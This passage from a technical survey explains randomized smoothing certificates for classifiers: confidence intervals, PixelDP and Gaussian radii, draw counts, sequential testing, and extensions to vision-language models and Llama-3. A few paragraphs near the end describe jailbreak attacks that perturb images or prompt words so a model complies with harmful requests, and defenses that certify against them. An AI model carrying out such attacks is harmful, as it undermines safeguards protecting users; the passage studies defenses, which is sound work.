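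In their curves of certified accuracy, which of the older methods does better depends on the noise. When the votes are spread over many labels, typically with a lot of noise, the correction for all the labels beats the shortcut, and class partitioning does about as well as the correction. When most votes go to one label, typically with less noise, the shortcut does best and class partitioning comes close. In between, class partitioning beats both. They found the same pattern on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but the gains on ImageNet were slightly larger. They attribute this to ImageNet's larger number of labels, which makes a full correction loosen the bounds more.

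Two invented cases, each with 1,000 labels, 10,000 estimation draws and α = 0.001, help explain the pattern. In the first, every draw is a vote for the winner. In the second, the winner gets 45% of the votes, two rivals get 25% and 15%, and many small labels share the other 15%. Assuming the selection draws have the same proportions, the first case has three groups and the second has four.

| Method | Unanimous votes | Winner with 45% |
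|---|---|---|
| One against the rest | 3.20σ | No certificate |
| Correction for all 1,000 labels | 2.99σ | 0.21σ |
| Class partitioning | 3.16σ | 0.23σ |
| Fixed winner, α split in two | 3.17σ | 0.23σ |

Class partitioning doesn't give the worst result in either column, which fits the experiment. However, Delattre and colleagues didn't test the method in the last row, which is simpler and at least as good on any set of draws. Class partitioning already picks its winner from separate selection draws, so the argument for two limits applies to it directly. It allows each limit an error probability of α/3 or less, although α/2 is enough, and merging labels can only raise the rivals' upper limit. If the same selection draws pick the winner and every rival gets its own upper limit at α/2, the certified radius is never smaller than with class partitioning, and no groups are needed.

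## How do the intervals certify that a prediction is robust?

A confidence interval bounds a label's expected score on the original input x, but a certificate covers perturbed inputs x′ on which nobody has run the network. The certificate therefore also needs a bound on how much the expected scores can change between x and x′. PixelDP gets this bound from differential privacy. The Gaussian certificate that replaced PixelDP's derives the bound directly from the noise distribution and gives a radius about three times as large in the running example.

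### From private noise to stable scores

Under the privacy inequality introduced earlier, a perturbation of the covered size can raise the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. For Laplace noise, ε follows from the density, which at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Shifting the centre by d changes |z| by at most d, so it changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(d/b). With independent noise on many coordinates, these factors multiply, and d becomes the sum of the absolute shifts, known as the 1-norm. If the layers before the noise increase the 1-norm of a change by a factor of at most Δ, a perturbation of size L shifts the centre by at most ΔL. The inequality then holds with ε = ΔL/b and δ = 0.

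Gaussian noise has no such limit, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without bound in the tails, so δ is needed to account for them. Lecuyer and colleagues use a standard result that requires ε ≤ 1 and a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, with sizes now measured in the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean distance).

The layers after the noise can't weaken the guarantee, because any set of score vectors corresponds to a set of noisy values that produce them, and the inequality already holds for that set. This argument fails only if some connection carries x around the noise layer. Training tends to scale up the layers before the noise until the noise hardly matters, which would void the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by holding the sensitivity Δ fixed throughout training.

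As before, integrating the privacy inequality over all score levels gives a limit on the expected scores, the stability bound:

μₖ(x) ≤ e^ε · μₖ(x′) + δ.

It holds equally with x and x′ swapped.

### PixelDP's condition

Let A be the winner and B any rival. Used in one direction, the stability bound says that the winner keeps at least (μ_A − δ)/e^ε after the perturbation. Used in the other, it says that the rival reaches at most e^ε · μ_B + δ. The prediction can't change if the first number is larger than the second. Multiplying both by e^ε gives

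μ_A > e^(2ε) · μ_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The exponent is 2ε because the perturbation might lower the winner by a factor of e^ε and raise the rival by the same factor.

The defender knows only the intervals. Write l_A for the lower end of the winner's interval and u_B for the highest upper end among the rivals. If

l_A > e^(2ε) · u_B + (1 + e^ε)δ,

and all the intervals are valid, then the exact expected scores satisfy the condition too. A false certificate therefore requires at least one interval to miss, which happens with probability at most α.

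With Laplace noise, δ is zero, so the condition becomes ε < ½ ln(l_A/u_B). For the running example, with ten labels, 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, the largest ε is as follows.

| Interval | l_A | u_B | Largest ε | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sample means taken as exact) | 0.900 | 0.040 | 1.56 | – |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.861 | 0.079 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Hoeffding | 0.830 | 0.110 | 1.01 | 35% |

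At a fixed noise level, the certified size is εb/Δ, so it shrinks by the same percentage as ε. Using Hoeffding's inequality therefore reduces the certified size by about a third.

On a logarithmic scale, 93% of that loss comes from the runner-up. Its upper end is 2.8 times its sample mean, while the winner's lower end is only 8% below the winner's sample mean. For this reason, Hoeffding's sharper inequality, which gave the runner-up a slightly lower upper end than the empirical Bernstein bound did, also gives a slightly larger ε, 1.22.

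Lecuyer and colleagues use σ in two ways, so converting ε into a perturbation size requires knowing which one is meant. In their description of the noise layer, σ is the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, √2 · ΔL/ε. In their formula for the largest certified size, σ = ΔL/ε, which is the scale b. Each formula is correct for its own meaning of σ, but using the standard deviation in the second overstates the certified size by 41%. With a standard deviation of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, the certified size in the Hoeffding row is 0.71, not 1.01.

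The condition is also weaker than it needs to be. The quantity 1 − A_A, the share of the score that the winner does not get, lies between 0 and 1 as well, so the stability bound applies to it. With δ = 0, the winner's expected score at x′ is then at least 1 − e^ε(1 − μ_A), and the prediction is safe if

e^ε · (1 − μ_A + μ_B) < 1.

In the running example, the new condition raises the largest ε from 1.56 to 1.97 with exact means, from 1.19 to 1.52 with empirical Bernstein intervals, and from 1.01 to 1.27 with Hoeffding intervals. But with expected scores of 0.20 and 0.05, it allows an ε of only 0.16, while the original condition allows 0.69. Both conditions use the same intervals, so a certificate can use whichever gives the larger ε without increasing the failure probability.

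### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen and colleagues dropped differential privacy and took a more direct approach. Suppose we know only that the classifier returns a label with probability p when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. They asked how low that probability could be when the same noise is added to a point x′ at distance r from x.

The noise around x′ has the same bell shape, moved by r. The ratio of the moved density to the original one rises steadily in the direction from x to x′ and doesn't depend on any other direction. To make the label do as badly as possible at x′, we should place its region where this ratio is smallest, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary facing x′. For the region to have probability p at x, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x towards x′. The point x′ is r closer to that boundary (or beyond it), so the label's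 probability there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, proves that no other region does worse. The same argument shows that a rival can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, these limits hold regardless of the model's architecture or the particular x. Setting them equal and solving for r gives the certified radius:

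R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues proved this for votes. It also holds for averaged scores, because a lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* shows that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its Gaussian average changes by at most r/σ over a distance r. The defender again substitutes l_A and u_B for the exact values. If the defender adds the noise after a layer with 2-norm sensitivity Δ, the same argument applies to that layer's output, and the defender must divide the radius by Δ.

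The earlier PixelDP example shows how loose the privacy-based bounds are. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the stability bound guaranteed only that an expected score of 0.90 stays above 0.31. Applying the bound to 1 − A_A instead raises this lower bound to 0.68. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.54 times the perturbation size, for which the true worst case is Φ(1.28 − 0.39), or 0.81.

The gap arises partly because the pair (ε, δ) has to cover every possible set of outputs, so it can't be adjusted to this label's probability of 0.90. The standard formula linking ε and δ to the noise is also loose, and its requirement that ε ≤ 1 caps the certificate. In Cohen and colleagues' restatement, the PixelDP radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even when the winning label has an expected score of exactly 1. For the network that Lecuyer and colleagues built for L = 0.1, that cap is about 0.145. This is consistent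 with their observation on CIFAR-10 that the network built for L = 0.3 has higher certified accuracy than the L = 0.1 network at sizes above 0.14.

Here are both Gaussian certificates for the running example, using the same interval ends as before.

| Interval | Privacy argument | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (sample means taken as exact) | 0.50σ | 1.52σ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.42σ | 1.25σ |
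| Hoeffding | 0.35σ | 1.09σ |

Switching to the better formula triples the radius, a far larger gain than any change of interval gives. With that formula, Hoeffding's inequality reduces the radius by 28% and the empirical Bernstein bound reduces it by 18%.

The two probabilities alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. If they sum to at most 1, then for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that has exactly those probabilities at x and changes its prediction at x′. One example is a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, where the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

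For other classifiers the formula can greatly understate the robust radius. Suppose a classifier whose input is a single number gives label 2 inside a band around zero and label 1 outside it, and that noise added at the centre of the band moves the input outside it 54% of the time. This probability rises as the input moves away from the centre, so the smoothed prediction is label 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change it. At the centre, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1σ, because a flat boundary 0.1σ away would give the same probability.

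With the one-against-rest shortcut, the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(l_A).

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that, with exact probabilities, this radius is never larger than the two-label radius. If we treat the running example's means as exact, it is 1.28σ instead of 1.52σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because, in their experience, the probability that doesn't go to the top label usually goes to a single runner-up. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict certified radii without the sampling, describes computing this radius from a Clopper–Pearson limit as the standard procedure.

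### Why the radius has a ceiling even when every draw agrees

The certified radius is finite even if no perturbation could change the prediction, because the lower limit stays below 1 even when every draw agrees. With α = 0.001 and the one-against-rest form, the bounds allow the following maximum radii.

| Draws | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.10σ | 1.57σ |
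| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.92σ | 2.08σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.57σ | 2.52σ |

Hoeffding's simple formula needs 100,000 draws to do slightly better than Clopper–Pearson does with 1,000.

The reason is that Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. Its slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 5.7 at 0.9 and 297 at 0.999. Lowering the limit from 0.900 to 0.899 shortens the radius by 0.006σ, while lowering it from 0.999 to 0.998 shortens it by 0.21σ. An estimation error that barely changes the radius in the middle of the range can therefore remove a good part of a large radius.

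The columns differ because the bounds leave different amounts of probability for the rival labels after n unanimous draws. Clopper–Pearson leaves about 6.9/n and the empirical Bernstein bound about 17.7/n. Hoeffding's formula leaves 1.86/√n, which shrinks much more slowly. Even a large reduction in this leftover probability increases the radius only modestly, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast. A hundred times as many draws lowers the Clopper–Pearson leftover a hundredfold but raises the maximum radius only from 2.46σ to 3.81σ.

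The ceiling is visible in published results. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy falls gradually from 57% at radius zero to 29% at radius 1.5, and then it is zero at radius 2.0, because the ceiling with 100,000 draws is 3.81 × 0.5, or about 1.9. Voráček also traces the sharp drops at the end of such curves to the Clopper–Pearson interval. (The summary table at the front of the paper by Cohen and colleagues credits their 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. Their detailed table credits it to σ = 1, which must be right.)

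The largest radius the method can certify grows in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. With σ = 1, it can certify radii up to 3.8 but classifies only 44% of pictures correctly to begin with.

### Certified accuracy from PixelDP to 2026

Lecuyer and colleagues reported the first certified results for a dataset as large as ImageNet. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, their network built for L = 0.1 classified 59% of the images correctly with a certificate against every perturbation whose 2-norm was smaller than 0.09. Their network built for L = 0.3 did so for 40% of the images, with certificates for 2-norms up to 0.2.

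They suggest using certificates to compute certified accuracy over a test set, as above, or to act only on certified predictions and pass the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified size above 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct.

Those certified sizes are very small. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 1.0 can change one pixel value from black to white, 100 values by 25 of the 255 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only a third of a step.

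The sizes have grown since. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) built on the 2022 denoising method of Carlini and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones). The denoiser's mistakes leave traces that make the classifier less accurate, so they retrained the classifier on the noise patterns that harmed its predictions most. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, and its figures for the 2022 method are for the retrained version.

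| 2-norm radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The newest column rests on only 100 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points, and much of the lead over the 2022 method could be due to which pictures were sampled. The improvement since 2019 is too large to explain that way. It comes from a better network, which now gives the right label much more consistently under noise, rather than from better statistics. Hedayatnia and colleagues use the same radius formula and the same α as in 2019, with a tenth of the draws.

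Certifying the largest radii requires nearly unanimous votes. With σ = 1 and 10,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.20, and certifying a picture at radius 3.0 requires the winning label to get at least 9,997 of the 10,000 votes.

Another way to achieve consistency is to train a single network to represent a picture the same way at every noise level, with no separate denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 5.3% higher on average than the 2022 diffusion method's, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, and that it takes 85 times less computation to run.

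*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses differential privacy, this time to analyse a denoiser that works in several guided steps, and tests the method on 250 ImageNet pictures. Taking the majority of five denoised versions for each draw, instead of using one, lowered accuracy on clean pictures but raised certified accuracy, because the votes on easy pictures moved closer to unanimous, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. If each version were independently right 90% of the time, a majority of five would be right 99.1% of the time, and the one-against-rest radius would grow from 1.28σ to 2.38σ.

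PixelDP's Laplace certificate is still a baseline for perturbations measured in the 1-norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares it on CIFAR-10 with a tighter Laplace bound and a method that uses uniform noise, both from 2020. All three results are for networks trained on noisy images.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
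| Laplace noise, PixelDP's bound | 55.7% | 33.2% | 6.4% |
| Laplace noise, 2020 bound | 60.4% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Uniform noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |

Without noise in training, PixelDP's bound gives a certified accuracy of 10.6% at radius 0.5, about the same as random guessing among ten labels. Training with noise therefore matters far more here than the choice between the two Laplace bounds.

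The same paper reports much higher figures for its own method, including 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0 with Laplace noise. It gets them by treating the network as linear near the input and fitting a standard distribution to the scores. The intervals in PixelDP hold for any network because they come from draws of the network itself. A figure based on an approximation of the network is a certificate only if the approximation error is also bounded, so the 84.3% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

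## How many draws does a given precision need?

To estimate ten expected scores to within 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality needs 49,518 draws. The number comes from solving the half-width formula for K labels for n,

n = ln(2K/α) / (2t²),

and rounding up. The table shows the effect of changing each quantity.

| Half-width t | Labels K | α | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
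| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 38,005 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 49,518 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 72,544 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.000001 | 84,057 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.001 | 198,070 |

Halving t quadruples the number of draws. The failure probability α and the number of labels K have much less effect, because they appear only inside the logarithm. A hundred times as many labels requires 46% more draws, and a failure probability a thousand times smaller requires 70% more. For the same reason, a method that shares α among fewer labels, such as the class partitioning of Delattre and colleagues, can at best roughly halve the number of draws for 1,000 labels.

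### When the scores vary little

An empirical Bernstein bound needs far fewer draws when the variance is low. Write B for ln(4K/α), as before, and treat n − 1 as n. Setting the half-width equal to t then gives a quadratic equation in √n, with the solution

n ≈ (√(2VB) + √(2VB + 28Bt/3))² / (4t²).

For ten labels and α = 0.001, the formula gives these numbers.

| Sample variance V | Draws for t = 0.01 | Draws for t = 0.005 | Ratio |
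|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57,800 | 222,000 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 6,060 | 16,900 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 3,310 | 7,460 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 2,470 | 4,950 | 2.0 |

At the running example's variance of 0.01, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about an eighth as many draws as Hoeffding's inequality for a half-width of 0.01. The last column shows that extra precision also requires a smaller increase in draws as the variance falls. The half-width t is the sum of a term proportional to √(V/n) and a term proportional to 1/n. The number of draws n grows like 1/t² when the first term dominates and like 1/t when the second does. The two terms are equal when t is about 1.7 times V, so for a label with a variance of 0.01, n grows like 1/t only at half-widths well above 0.017. For any variance above zero, n grows like 1/t² once t is small enough.

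Unlike Hoeffding's formula, this one can't give an exact n before drawing, because V is still unknown. A small pilot batch gives a rough estimate of V for planning. If the pilot underestimates the variance, the final interval will be wider than planned but still valid, as long as n was fixed before the final draws began.

### Telling two labels apart

Choosing the label with the highest expected score takes less precision when the top two labels are far apart. If their sample means differ by g, their intervals don't overlap as long as the half-width is below g/2. Putting t = g/2 into Hoeffding's formula gives

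n = 2 ln(2K/α) / g².

With ten labels and α = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 requires 1,981 draws, a gap of 0.5 requires 80, and the running example's gap of 0.86 requires 27.

If g is the gap between the true expected scores, the same n gives the label with the highest expected score the highest sample mean with probability at least 1 − α, because each sample mean is then off by less than g/2. The intervals may still overlap, because the sample gap can be much smaller than g. To ensure in advance that they separate with the same probability, the half-width has to be below g/4, which takes four times as many draws, or 7,923 for a true gap of 0.1.

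A robustness certificate needs more precision than either of these, because it must also leave room for the effect of a perturbation.

### What PixelDP's draws cost

Lecuyer and colleagues measured the average time to make a prediction for one image.

| Draws | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 s |
| 10 | 0.02 s |
| 100 | 0.13 s |
| 1,000 | 1.23 s |

Beyond the first hundred, each extra draw takes about 0.0012 seconds, roughly an eighth of the time for a single draw on its own, because the hardware can process many noisy copies together. Certifying a prediction typically took about 300 draws and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as one draw. For a plain prediction without a certificate, 25 draws were enough in practice and took three times as long as one. Training slowed only slightly, from 0.65 seconds per step on CIFAR-10 to at most 0.66.

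Both draw counts are empirical, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't guarantee that they are enough. With 25 draws, ten labels and α = 0.001, it can only separate labels whose scores differ by at least 0.89. Most images may well have a clear top label after 25 draws, but images whose top scores are close need many more.

With 300 draws, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.128. Even if the top label scored 1 on every draw and the others scored 0, its lower end would be 0.872 and their upper ends 0.128. PixelDP's check at ε = 1 requires the top label's lower end to exceed e² times the highest upper end among the other labels, plus a term for δ. No image could pass, because e² × 0.128 is about 0.95, which is already more than 0.872. With δ = 0.05, an image can pass only with at least 526 draws. An empirical Bernstein bound makes passing possible at 300 draws, because its half-width is 0.083 when the scores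 are the same on every draw. So 300 draws is reasonable for steady scores with an empirical Bernstein bound, or for certifying smaller perturbations, but it is too few for Hoeffding's inequality at the full perturbation size.

### Why stopping early breaks the guarantee

The formulas above give the number of draws to plan for, but many images need fewer. Voráček describes two problems with a fixed plan of 100,000 draws. In the first, ten draws are enough to see that an image can't be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. In the second, 100,000 draws are slightly too few, but the interval has used the whole failure probability, so drawing more and testing again isn't allowed.

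Stopping as soon as the interval looks good isn't allowed either, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true value. Suppose a network votes for each of two labels with probability 1/2, so any claim that label A has a majority is false. With α = 0.001, ten unanimous votes for A give a Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 0.501, which supports the false claim. This happens in 1 batch in 1,024, within the allowed 0.1%. Now suppose that whenever the first ten votes are not unanimous, someone takes four more draws and tests all 14. Thirteen votes for A out of 14 also put the lower limit above one half. The second test alone would fail on 0.09% of batches, but the two-step procedure fails on 0.16%.

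### Splitting α over planned checks

One remedy is to decide beforehand when to check, and divide α among the checks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test whether a prediction is robust at a radius r chosen in advance. The method picks the winner from a separate batch of 100 draws, then goes through up to four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 new draws.

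1. Compute a lower limit for the winner's vote probability from the stage's draws, with failure probability α/4. If the limit is high enough for radius r, issue the certificate.
2. Otherwise, compute an upper limit. If even that is too low for radius r, give up.
3. If neither limit settles the question, go on to the next stage. After the fourth stage, abstain.

By the union bound, the probability of a false certificate is at most α. The last stage uses 120,000 draws instead of the usual 100,000 to make up for its smaller share of α. If the vote is unanimous, the lower bound on the top label's probability is (α/4)^(1/120,000), which is almost the same as the usual α^(1/100,000), so the largest certifiable radius barely changes.

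On CIFAR-10, with r and σ both 0.25 and an ordinary noise-trained network, 75.4% of images finished in the first stage, 16.0% in the second, 5.6% in the third and 3.0% in the fourth. The average was about 4,900 draws per image, a twentieth of the standard number, and about 80% of all draws went to the 3% of images that reached the last stage. At r = 0.75, the saving was only sixfold, because a larger radius requires a higher vote probability. The largest reported saving is 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks at r = 0.25.

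Each stage uses only its own draws. The union bound would also allow pooling them with earlier draws, but this would gain little because each stage is about ten times as large as the one before. This large increase in size is a more serious limitation, since an image that needs 12,000 draws fails at the third stage and then uses 120,000 more.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the checks. It gives an interval after every draw, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain μ. Someone can therefore stop at any n, for any reason, and rely on the current interval.

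The simplest construction gives each n its own share of α. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the inner workings of neural networks, uses Hoeffding intervals with failure probability

αₙ = 6α/(π²n²).

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the shares add up to α. For one label at α = 0.001, the half-width after 1,000 draws is 0.105, compared with 0.062 for an interval planned for exactly 1,000 draws. Reaching a half-width of 0.062 takes roughly three times as many draws.

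Voráček reduces this cost by updating the interval only when the number of draws has doubled. At n = 2ᵏ the interval gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These shares also add up to α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms except the first cancel. Between updates, the last interval remains valid. With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width after 1,024 draws is 0.078, compared with 0.061 for a single planned interval. In the long run the width shrinks in proportion to

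√((ln(1/α) + ln ln n)/n),

and the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far sample means wander, rules out any faster rate. Updating after every draw with shares like 1/n² gives ln n in place of ln ln n. (Voráček's experiments use Clopper–Pearson-type intervals and update them whenever n has grown by 10%, so that an interval is never badly out of date.)

His second construction uses a betting game like the earlier one, but for votes. To test a candidate vote probability p, the gambler estimates the winner's vote share after i draws as q = (h + ½)/(i + 1), where h is the winner's number of votes so far. The next draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/p if it is a vote for the winner, and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) otherwise. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Ville's inequality extends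 Markov's inequality from one moment to all moments, because a gambler who stops on reaching 1/α is still playing a fair game and can't expect to end with more than the starting wealth of 1. The sequence therefore excludes p permanently once the wealth reaches 1/α.

An interval that lets you stop at any time is only modestly looser than one planned for a fixed n. After n unanimous votes, the gambler's wealth is about 1/(pⁿ√(πn)), so the lower limit is about (α/√(πn))^(1/n). With 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.989, compared with 0.993 for the fixed-n interval. The one-against-rest radius is then 2.29σ instead of 2.46σ, a 7% reduction.

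Voráček compared both sequences with the four-stage method on CIFAR-10, using noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows the average number of draws needed to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius.

| Radius | Planned stages | Doubling-type sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The planned stages used 1.7 to 3.7 times as many draws as the betting sequence. When the experiment was repeated with a retrained network, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.9, so it depends on the network. All the methods used far fewer than 100,000 draws.

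The savings are large because most images have vote probabilities far from the threshold. If a label's true vote probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the chance that 1,000 draws place it on the wrong side is at most about two in a billion. Using 100,000 draws on that image would only reduce an already negligible error.

These savings depend on having a yes-or-no question. In another test, Voráček kept drawing until the interval reached a target width. The betting sequence needed 20,918 draws on average for a total width of 0.03 and 199,771 for 0.01. Cutting the width to a third therefore took about 9.6 times as many draws, close to the ninefold increase that the 1/t² rule predicts.

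### A randomised Clopper–Pearson interval

Voráček also removes the slack in the Clopper–Pearson interval. His version draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1. For a label with k votes, the lower limit is then the value of p at which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

W = 1 gives the ordinary limit, and any smaller W gives a higher one. The failure probability is now exactly α, and no other valid interval is more likely to exclude values below the true p.

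After a unanimous vote, the randomised limit is (α/W)^(1/n). This can exceed α^(1/n), the highest valid limit for methods that use only the votes, because it also uses W. With 1,000 unanimous votes and W = 0.5, the radius rises from 2.46σ to 2.50σ, so the typical gain is small. If W is α or less, a unanimous vote gives a limit of 1 and an infinite certified radius. The guarantee still holds, because W is that small only about one time in 1,000 when α = 0.001, but few users would want such a certificate. Users must also draw W only once, because redrawing it until the radius looks good is another form of optional stopping.

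### Improving the network instead of drawing more

More draws bring the lower limit closer to the winner's true vote probability but can't change that probability. Horváth and colleagues raise it by averaging the logits of several networks, trained identically except for the random seed. The winner loses a draw when the noise pushes another label's logit above its own, which happens less often if the margin between them varies less. In their model, using k networks multiplies the variance of that margin by

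(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ measures how strongly different networks' responses are correlated. If ζ were 0.5, three networks would cut the variance by a third, and no number of networks could cut it by more than half. This fits their finding that three to five networks give most of the benefit.

In a model fitted to one image, using an ensemble of 50 networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many draws from one network raised it by only 28%. The average gains over a test set are much smaller. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648 with ordinary noise training, and from 0.708 to 0.756 with a training method that already encourages consistent predictions. With the same total computation, the ensemble still did better at most radii. A single network with more draws did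 better only at radii too large to certify with the ensemble's smaller number of draws.

The ensemble can also use less computation. If the first few networks agree on a draw, the method averages their outputs and skips the remaining networks. With ten networks and a requirement that the first five agree, this cut certification time by about a third without reducing the average certified radius.

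### Draw counts for large models

Each draw takes more computation in a larger network, and recent work uses fewer draws. The number per image fell from 100,000 in 2019 to 10,000 in the 2025 ImageNet experiments of Delattre and colleagues. Yan and colleagues use 300 for their 2026 vision transformers. They also accept 95% confidence, which increases the radius they can certify with so few draws. For Gaussian noise on the input, 300 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 2.00σ at 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001) and 2.33σ at 95% (α = 0.05).

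In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about a picture, against an attacker who alters the picture so that the model complies with a harmful request. They keep the prompt fixed, add noise to the picture, and have a second language model classify each answer as harmful or harmless. Each classification is a vote, so the usual Clopper–Pearson limit applies.

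On four A100 graphics processors, up to about 50 draws took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer, because the draws run in parallel. A hundred draws took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 draws would take more than an hour per picture.

They also derive a rule for how much of the radius survives with fewer draws. If the winning answers mostly have vote probabilities above 0.7, the average radius from n draws is about

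1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius with unlimited draws, where z is 3.29 at α = 0.001. That gives 46% for 100 draws, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In the experiment, 100 draws gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 draws and about half of the radius from 10,000. These are nearly the same proportions as the ceilings for unanimous votes, which are 1.50σ, 2.46σ and 3.20σ. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% between 10,000 draws and 100. Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer draws as minimal, which is hard to square with losing half the radius. But 100 draws are a sensible choice if the radius they can certify is large enough for the application.

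Certificates for text need a different kind of noise. A common method hides most of the words in a prompt at random, runs the model on the rest, and counts votes. Suppose each draw keeps k of N words, and an attacker changes r of them. A draw misses every changed word with probability

P₀ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Those draws give the same votes as before, so the winner's vote probability falls by at most 1 − P₀. The prediction is safe if the winner's lower limit exceeds 3/2 − P₀.

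For a text of 100 words, with 10 kept in each draw and α = 0.001, certifying one changed word takes at least 14 draws, even if the votes are unanimous. Certifying five takes at least 79, and certifying six takes at least 307. No number of draws can certify seven, because P₀ is then below one half. More than a few hundred draws can therefore help only when the votes are not unanimous.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to Llama-3 with α = 0.001 in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They reduce the computation per draw by processing the fixed part of the prompt once and reusing the result. But their printed condition requires the winner's lead over its rival to exceed only 1 − 2P₀, whereas the argument above requires it to exceed 2 − 2P₀. In the example with five changed words, their condition would accept any proven majority, so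 using it would result in certificates being issued after far too few draws.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hidden words with synonyms chosen using a dictionary and a measure of word similarity. Earlier work had a language model write the replacements, so this saves a model call on each draw. *CluCERT* also groups the altered prompts by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent draws, but the remaining votes are not independent because the whole batch determines which prompts are kept.

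## What does the stated confidence level cover, and what can void it?

A certificate at 99.9% confidence has at most a 0.1% chance of failing over the random draws for one input. This chance does not increase if an attacker sees the certificate before choosing a perturbed input x′, because if the intervals at x are valid, the limits on how far the expected scores can move hold for every x′ within the certified radius at once.

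### One input or a thousand

If 1,000 inputs are certified with α = 0.001 each, the expected number of false certificates is at most one. Each input has its own draws, so if every certificate had exactly a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 63%.

To have 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are true, we apply the union bound again and give each input α/1,000. With ten labels, this raises the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula from 9.9 to 16.8, so we need 70% more draws.

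| Certificates that must all hold | α for each | ln(2K/α) | Draws per input for a half-width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.90 | 49,518 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 16.81 | 84,057 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 23.72 | 118,595 |

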